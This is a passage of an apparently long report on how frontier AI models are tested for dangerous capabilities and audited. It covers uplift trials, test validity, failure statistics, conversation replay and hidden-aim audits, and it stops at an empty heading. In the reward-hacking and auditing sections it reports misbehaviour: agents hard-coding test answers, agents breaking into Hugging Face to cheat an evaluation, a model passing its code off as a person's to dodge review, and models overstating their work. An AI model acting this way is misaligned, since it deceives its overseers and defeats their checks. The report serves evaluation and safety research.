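| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time | Experts judge that the model would help | These experts did not get much help from it |
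| Uplift trial | Recruiting and supervising two or more groups of people | The model makes people better at the task | The model adds little for people like these |

Although question sets cost little to run, they are expensive to make. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to answer its troubleshooting questions as a human baseline, and they averaged 22 per cent. Models now score more than twice that. A good score still doesn't show that someone with the model could do the work in a laboratory, because the questions have fixed answers and answering them doesn't involve dealing with equipment that breaks.

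In an automated agent task, a program checks whether the model did what it was asked to do. The results are strong evidence of hacking ability, because a computer can confirm that an attack succeeded. They are weaker evidence in biology, where Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments, because it is increasingly unsure that the scores predict whether the designs would function.

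In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0, no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. When experts disagree this much, the choice of experts can determine the result. MCNAIR suspects that Anthropic used fewer than ten experts, and criticises the lack of an outside check.

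An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model, instead of relying on experts' opinions. One group uses the model, a control group works without it but usually has internet access, and graders score both. The difference in scores is the uplift. Such a trial can show that a knowledgeable model is hard to use, or that a mediocre one prevents beginners' mistakes. OpenAI treats its question sets as provisional compared with such trials, and says that further trials in real laboratories may change its decision to treat Astra as High.

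Trials are slow, however, so a developer often has to start them before the model is finished. Anthropic's human testers, for example, generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may also skip trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

### Biological and chemical weapons

In April 2026, Anthropic ran an uplift trial on virology protocols for Claude Mythos Preview, and graders counted the critical failures in each group's work. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports an average of 11.6 critical failures for the control group, which had only the internet, about 6.5 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, another summary of Anthropic's results, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68.

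Participants using Mythos Preview had 63 per cent fewer critical failures than those using the internet alone, and about a third fewer than those using the earlier model. This is a large effect, but the average participant still had several critical failures, and one is presumably enough to ruin a protocol. The trial also measured only written work, and someone with a good protocol can still fail in the lab.

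Anthropic, like OpenAI, has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold but not the second.

The test for CB-2 was a harmless exercise that calls for similar skills. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of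 nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

This is evidence that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists. But every team had the model, so nobody can calculate its uplift from the exercise, and there were only five teams. Anthropic ran a larger version in the autumn, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the plans made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken people 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

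The automated tests alone would not have kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In the RNA test, its predictions beat those of 90 per cent of the 57 people who had taken it, and its best designs beat those of at least 75 per cent. Anthropic considers such results necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient. It kept the model below CB-2 because of weaknesses that people noticed while working with it: the model rarely had new ideas, went along with poor plans, sometimes misreported what papers had found, and presented guesses as firm figures.

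These are good reasons, but they come mainly from a helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspects has the same weaknesses as the final model in a more severe form. Anthropic replies that the weaknesses are also easy to find in the final model, and accepts that the mismatch between the two versions modestly lowers its confidence. Since the whole decision depends on these weaknesses, the final round of red-teaming should use the strongest version available.

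OpenAI relied more on numbers for its Critical threshold. It ran four tests based largely on unpublished laboratory data, which Astra could not have seen in training, and Astra scored below the level of concern on all four. It came closest on a test that involved predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble, scoring 0.528 against a level of 0.600. OpenAI set the levels for the three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. An outsider can at least check the scores against these levels, but nobody can check a judgement about the quality of a model's ideas in this way.

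### Cyberattack

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model it has placed at its Critical level for hacking. The level covered all software projects in 2023 but no longer does. A model now qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

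Standard tests were no longer much use at this level. OpenAI had already retired the ones it used for the High threshold because models solved nearly every task. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test based on known browser flaws, even at its lowest reasoning setting, but OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of the flaws. On 22 newly built challenges, nearly all involving unreported flaws, Astra solved 10 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one.

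OpenAI's specialists then gave Astra real, widely used software in a laboratory, including a web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra's attack on the browser succeeded after 29 hours, but the specialists then discovered that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on the protected operating system within 12 hours, using a previously unknown flaw.

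The results of Irregular's outside assessment were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which involve real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

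OpenAI's internal tests outweigh Irregular's results because a working attack proves that the attack is possible, whatever happened in other tests. Irregular's results alone might have led a reader to conclude that Astra was below Critical. The internal tests do not prove that Astra meets OpenAI's full definition of Critical, since a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. But OpenAI was right to err on the side of caution, because waiting for more examples would have meant treating a model with proven skill as if it were safe.

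### Automation of AI research

If models can do most of the work of AI research, later models may arrive faster than developers can prepare for them. OpenAI tests for this ability with tasks from its own work. In one, a model must find the causes of 41 real faults in research experiments, each of which took experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 per cent. In another, the model has five hours and one chip to improve a small language model through post-training. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below its High threshold for self-improvement.

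Anthropic has largely stopped using such tests. Its recent models beat the best human results on many of them, so it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of progress, which Anthropic interprets as a sustained doubling of its pace caused by AI.

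For the first part, Anthropic relied on its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1. They found that the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and was not close to replacing senior researchers. For the second, Anthropic used internal measurements, many of which it has kept out of its public risk report.

This evidence bears more directly on the question than any short test, but outsiders can check very little of it. Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 remained below the threshold also became harder to defend in November. Mowshowitz, who objects to the decision, reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. An estimate with that much uncertainty cannot show that the true figure is below 2. For its conclusion to be well supported, Anthropic would need to publish more of its measurements,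 or at least let outsiders inspect them.

### Why absence has become harder to show

One clear success shows that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks one, testers have to argue that nobody could get the model to succeed with better tools, more attempts, further training or more time. No experiment covers all those possibilities, so the argument always depends partly on how hard the testers tried.

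When models were weak, a simple set of questions was enough to show that they lacked a dangerous capability. A model that could not answer basic questions about virology, for example, was not going to design a virus. The leading models now pass most of the easy tests, which removes this evidence of safety but does not show that the models are dangerous. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, observes that formal tests keep reaching their ceilings, so decisions about thresholds rest on judgement. METR ran into the same difficulty with Mythos 5 in June.

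The companies' wording has changed accordingly. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. That uncertainty was enough to justify stronger safeguards. Later tests on real software allowed OpenAI to claim that Astra had reached that level. In June, Anthropic described its decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

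Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. He also doubts that the current method will detect in time a model that does cross the threshold. Anthropic could answer his question by stating before the next exercise which result would count as crossing the threshold, such as a minimum feasibility score from a set share of teams. The cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but setting it in advance would stop the company from raising the standard after seeing the results.

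Developers can also act as though a model has an ability without proving that it does. Anthropic does this for CB-1, and it gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than its weaker models although it had placed neither at CB-2. This is the safer choice when evidence is unclear, and it means the developer has to show that the safeguards are strong enough rather than that the model lacks the ability. It also gives developers less reason to keep measuring. Anthropic acknowledges that once the required safeguards are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. The public would then know less about what the model could do if those safeguards failed.

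## Deciding which evaluations count and how many tests are enough

Even a careful assessment of a finished model includes some tests that measure the wrong thing and others that have too few questions to support a conclusion. Before anyone compares the scores with a threshold, the developer or auditor should decide which tests to count as evidence and how much chance alone could have changed each result. Adding questions does not fix a test that measures the wrong skill, and even a well-designed test with 20 questions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

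### Six conditions for admitting a test

A test should measure the ability the developer makes a claim about, which researchers call construct validity. To check this, evaluators can define the ability in writing before they choose the test, then read a sample of the items and have experts confirm the answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a failure in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Part of the test measured whether agents could tell which tasks they would get right, but the answer key contained mistakes, so an agent that confidently solved a task could look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's score on this measure improved.

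The items should also be absent from the training data, because a model may otherwise remember the answers, a problem evaluators call contamination. The most direct check is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment, GSM-Symbolic, in which near-perfect scores declined after the details of school mathematics problems were varied. The decline suggests memorisation but does not prove it, since some of the new versions may have been harder. A clearer case is the hacking test in which GPT-6 Astra got full credit for exploiting a flaw it had learned in training instead of the one it was given. The usual safeguard is to keep test items secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers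 have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Repeating a test should give about the same result. Princeton researchers ran each task five times on 14 leading models and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. An average score doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks from one that has a 70 per cent chance on each. Given five attempts at each task, the second agent would solve nearly all of them at least once.

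Scores near the bottom or top of a test's range cannot distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. Evaluators should compare each score with the guessing rate and with the highest score possible without cheating, which may be well below 100 per cent. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating. The same problem makes METR's time-horizon estimates very imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

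The ceiling can also depend on the test's format. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test where the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version had reached its ceiling, which would mean it hid a real gain in a dangerous skill.

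A test's setting should resemble actual use, or its score will be a poor guide to what happens after release. The best check is to use the test to predict something about real use, then compare the prediction with the outcome. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" did badly on this check, although they come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as many as guessing would. Another problem with artificial tests is that models can recognise them.

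Finally, someone else should be able to rerun the test. A developer can check this by giving another team the items, settings and model version and seeing whether its score falls within the stated margin. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 failed even a weaker version of this condition. It included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning. This condition conflicts with the need to keep items secret, but a developer can largely resolve that by publishing one harmless example and letting a trusted outside team run the full set.

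### Four kinds of test compared

The table applies the six conditions to four common kinds of test. The entries describe typical examples, so a particular test may do better or worse.

| Condition | Public question set | Private agent suite | Expert red-team exercise | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the ability claimed | Partly: knowledge, but little practical skill | Yes, for the steps it includes | Partly: experts judge the help without completing the task | Yes, for people like the participants |
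| Items absent from training data | Doubtful | Probably, until items leak | Yes, if the experts devise new problems | Probably, if the task is new |
| A repeat agrees | Usually, with several hundred questions | Only with several runs of each task | Doubtful: it depends on the experts | Only with enough participants |
| Scores away from floor and ceiling | Often at the ceiling | Depends on the hardest tasks | Usually, but rating scales are coarse | Usually, though every novice may fail a hard task |
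| Setting resembles use | Weakly | Partly: tasks are tidier than real targets | Partly: experts are unlike most attackers | Most closely |
| Someone else can rerun it | Yes | Only with the owner's help | Only roughly | Yes, but slowly and at high cost |

No kind of test meets all six conditions. Even an uplift trial is partly artificial, because the organisers provide a clear goal, materials and often a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this removes obstacles a real attacker would face. It also warns that a trial with no measured effect may have had too few participants to detect one.

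A test that fails a condition can still support some conclusions. Contamination usually raises scores, so a low score on a contaminated test is still good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge being tested. If a model reaches the maximum score on a test, that can show it has the skill, but a newer model with the same score may still be better. An auditor should therefore record whether each fault raises or lowers the score, and reject the test only for conclusions that the fault could have produced.

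### What published guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most specific reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. It covers chemistry and biology benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation. Many are simple, such as stating the number of questions and the exact version of the model. Others require a developer to explain how it reached its decision, for example by stating which results would have proved its conclusion wrong and how long staff had to study the results before release. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to a single test.

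Reed and colleagues used the standard to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most tests independently, and the companies could object before publication. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the one in the Gemini report. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one company, and eight were fully met by at least one.

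None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would falsify the conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because a company that never says what result would change its conclusion can explain away any score. Mowshowitz made the same complaint in 2026 about Anthropic's biological threshold.

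The companies wrote their reports before the standard existed, so these figures are a baseline more than a measure of compliance. McCaslin also helped write both the standard and the comparison. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. OpenAI's 2026 system card for Astra improved in at least one respect, by giving the number of questions and a level of concern for each of the four tests for the company's High biological threshold.

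*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers automated benchmarks on any subject and goes step by step from setting objectives and choosing benchmarks to running the tests and reporting the results. It suggests that evaluators publish results for each item as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It treats the number of attempts at each item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, which is right for agents because their results often change between runs.

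In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, built on the draft with *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define the ability precisely in advance, calculate how many items they need, and check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. If they adjust the prompts, they should record each change and its effect on the score.

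This guidance leaves out agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials, which are now the main evidence in decisions about dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum covers them. For uplift trials, it recommends control groups, random assignment, blinding where appropriate and sufficient sample sizes, but it does not specify how many participants that means. Its report describes emerging practice among its members, so an auditor could not use it to pass or fail a developer.

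### How precise a pass rate is

The standard error measures how much a pass rate would vary by chance if evaluators drew a new set of test items. For a pass rate p on n independent items, it is:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the invented example from the start of the report, the model solved 71 of 100 hacking exercises. The standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100), or about 4.5 points. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 62 to 80 per cent. Halving this margin takes four times as many exercises, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of exercises.

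The interval describes how the model would do on other exercises of the same kind. In AI 800-3, from February 2026, NIST distinguishes this "generalized accuracy" from accuracy on the fixed set of items. The developer's forecast concerned the fixed set. It predicted a score between 40 and 60 on these particular 100 exercises, so only variation between runs could account for the miss. If three runs gave 69, 71 and 73, the forecast was clearly too low.

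Comparing two models requires more items than many evaluators expect. An evaluator needs about 350 independent items per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true pass rates of 60 and 70 per cent. Giving both models the same items usually reduces this number, because some of the chance variation cancels out. The same calculation applies to trials with people. If an AI model doubled novices' success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, an uplift trial would need about 80 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect. A trial with 10 people in each group would usually miss it.

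These figures assume that each result is independent, which is often false. Suppose the 100 exercises come from 20 programs, with five flaws in each. A model that understands a program will tend to find several of its flaws, so five successes on one program are weaker evidence than five successes on different programs. With equal groups of m items, the effective number of items is:

Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

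Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 exercises count as only about 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 56 and 86 per cent. Repeated runs of the same exercise are also correlated. Five runs of each exercise give 500 results, but with a correlation of 0.8 they count as only about 119 independent ones.

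NIST recommends a more flexible method, a regression called the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each item's difficulty and each model's ability. NIST tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Evaluators can also use it to find unusually hard items and check them for mistakes. A small evaluation team can start more simply, by stating how many separate groups its items come from.

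### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often end with no failures at all, and the standard error formula then gives zero, which is plainly wrong. The solution is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

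Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this permits in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 300,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 30,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | About 0.0003% | About 30 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model with no failures in 1,000 tests may have a true rate far below 0.3 per cent, but those tests alone cannot establish that. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent.

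A developer can use the rule in reverse to decide how many tests are enough. If it expects 10 million uses and will accept at most 10 failures, the failure rate must be at most one in a million, and showing this directly takes about 3 million tests without a failure. That may be reasonable for a rude reply that a program can easily detect. It is infeasible for help with a biological weapon, where experts have to grade the answers and a single failure could be catastrophic.

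The bound is also weaker if the tests are imperfect. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the correct bound after 1,000 clean tests is 0.6 per cent. If the 1,000 tests are 20 near-copies each of 50 prompts, they may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, which give a bound of about 6 per cent. The calculation applies only to uses like those in the test, so it does not cover attackers who keep changing their prompts until something works.

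Near-copies matter because real failures tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems. On one problem, about 82 per cent of a small OpenAI model's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. A test set that happened to leave out 2/7 would have made the model look much more reliable than it was.

### Estimating and forecasting rare failures

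Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes even more tests than bounding it. For a rate of one in 100,000, Kim and colleagues calculate that a standard error of one in a million requires about 10 million samples. Their alternative is importance sampling, which tests failure-prone inputs more often and weights the results to correct for this. If one kind of prompt makes up 1 per cent of use but half the tests, each failure on it counts as 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth, of a failure.

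In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling. It also revealed differences that don't show up in normal scores. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9 per cent accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. The method has so far worked on three small models and simple mathematics, where a program can check every answer. It requires a list of the features that may vary, and nobody has such a list for all the ways people use a chatbot.

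*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is how to predict failures that have not yet appeared in any test. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it refuses almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A large deployment includes some prompts with much higher probabilities than any in the test set, and these cause much of the risk.

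Their forecast uses extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Engineers use similar methods to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The steps are:

1. Estimate p for each of, say, 1,000 test prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating their scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are.
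4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. It would then fall to 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000, or a chance of about one in 460, and to 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, or about one in 60. A developer that had tested 1,000 prompts and seen no harmful answers would therefore forecast that someone sending 100,000 prompts would find one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

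Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also underestimated the risk less often, in 34 per cent of cases against 72 per cent, which matters because an underestimate makes a model seem safer than it is.

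A factor of 50 is still a large error, and most of these tests calculated only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often models would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no test prompt had produced the bad choice more than half the time, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

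The method assumes that the prompts a model receives in use come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the sources differ. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, while a popular chatbot receives billions of prompts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and used importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give them. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly. The results show that testing each request only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74 per cent of them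 at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Rewording a request could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. In one case, the estimated probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent, although the meaning stayed almost the same. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the rest, and the predictions were close. This supports forecasting less than it seems to, because they split the rewordings at random, so many requests in the second group were probably versions of requests in the first. The second group was also only a little over twice as large as the first. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors lack.

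Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a behaviour using only the model's answers. Their method finds the worst prompts in a sample, generates similar ones, keeps the worst of those, and repeats until it reaches the behaviour of interest. If each of two rounds keeps the worst tenth and 30 per cent of the final prompts show the behaviour, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 tests, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they studied only overlong and repetitive answers, and used artificial strings of tokens as prompts. They warn that the probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

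### Replaying real conversations

For more common failures, a developer can test the model on real conversations instead of inventing prompts. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts each type of misbehaviour in these replies, and OpenAI uses the rate as its forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic and compares the two rates.

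Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts. Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

The test on GPT-5.4 was the strictest, because OpenAI had registered its hypotheses and fixed the forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Replay beat the Challenging Prompts on six of the nine types where both gave a forecast, but it did no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. It was more accurate than that assumption on 11 of the 20 types, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer does not know beforehand which rates will change, so it should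 publish both the Replay forecast and the previous model's rate, and investigate when they differ greatly. The forecasts also included a software update that OpenAI made after releasing GPT-5.4, so they were not exactly what the company could have predicted before release.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over 10 million replies, that would be about 3,500 cases instead of the predicted 170.

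To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replayed rates should have matched the real ones, so any gap had to come from differences between the replay software and the live product. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main difference, but confirming that would take a forecast for a later model.

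Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses, a judge model could tell real sessions from simulated ones only about half the time, no better than guessing. This makes replay plausible for agents, though a convincing imitation may still produce the wrong failure rates.

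Outsiders can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given type of misbehaviour about 64 per cent of the time. An auditor without access to private data could use WildChat as a rough check on a developer's forecasts, but not as a replacement for them.

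Replay is likely to miss failures that are too rare for its sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures that depend on a tool or ability the previous model lacked, because no earlier conversation would have called for it. The developer therefore still needs tests designed around the new tool or ability, and if those tests find no failures, the result supports only the zero-failure bound.

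## Auditing a trained model for hidden aims and unwanted behaviour

A model can do well on every test of ability and still behave badly, because its training may have rewarded an aim that nobody intended. An audit must also establish what the model tends to do with its abilities, including in situations that ordinary users rarely create. Auditors question the model, test it in invented scenarios, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Researchers test these methods by planting flaws in models and counting how often auditors find them.

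### How training produces unintended aims

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose a model has to write a function, and a program checks the function on five test cases. A model that writes the five expected answers into the code gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. If this happens often enough, training strengthens the shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. An auditor cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has learned a shortcut for one kind of exercise or a general tendency to exploit how tasks are scored.

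Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts an extreme case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation. Milder cases occur in everyday work. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review.

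Staff noticed the false claim about the code because it happened in front of them. Other flaws may appear only when the model discusses a certain country, talks to employees of a certain company, or writes training data for another model. Most users would never see them, and an auditor who does not know the trigger has to find it among everything people could ask.

### Questioning the model

The simplest method is to talk to the model. An auditor tries different system prompts, poses as different users, continues conversations over many turns, and asks the model directly whether it has hidden aims. The model's answer to that question is weak evidence by itself, since training may also have taught it to deny having hidden aims.

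Three techniques get around a model's trained denials by changing the format of the conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "The behaviour I was trained to hide is", and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the auditor inserts the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. The invented users may resemble those in its training data. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue a plain document, such as an imaginary report on its own behaviour. All three need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers, so an outside auditor must get that access from the developer.

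### Automated auditing agents

A person has time for only a limited number of conversations with a model, so developers now give much of this work to other models. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from short seed instructions, each describing something to investigate. An auditing model turns each seed into a conversation with the model under audit, generating the setting and the other side's messages as it goes. Petri then grades the transcripts on how concerning and how bizarre they are, and people can read the ones with the highest scores. A related tool, Bloom, generates a set of tests for a behaviour that the auditor specifies. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train investigator models to search for prompts that bring out a given harmful behaviour.

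Agents like these can produce thousands of transcripts. A developer can also run the same seeds on several models and compare the scores, as Anthropic did for the four Claude models in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. But the results cover only the kinds of situation that the seeds describe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that Petri's default seeds mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. An agent working from them may never discover that a model invents citations.

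### Searching the training data and comparing checkpoints

An auditor with access to the training records can look for possible causes of unwanted behaviour. If the scoring program rewarded faked solutions in one set of exercises, for example, the auditor knows to test whether the finished model fakes solutions. The records of reinforcement learning are especially useful because they include the model's own attempts and its written reasoning. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic searched these records for reward hacking, lying, and passages in which the model mentioned the grader.

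Comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, can show when a behaviour appeared. The auditor gives each checkpoint the same prompts, finds the first one that misbehaves, and examines the training data from just before it. Anthropic used this method to track how often Mythos 5 reasoned about being graded. Such reasoning became more common as training went on, though its frequency varied between groups of coding exercises, and it was less common in normal use.

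Auditors can also compare the internal activity of two versions of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Minder and colleagues gave a language model the differences in activity before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than methods that only prompted the fine-tuned model. This works best when the extra training was narrow. Two major releases differ in almost every way, so the auditor has many more differences to explain.

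### Reading internal activity

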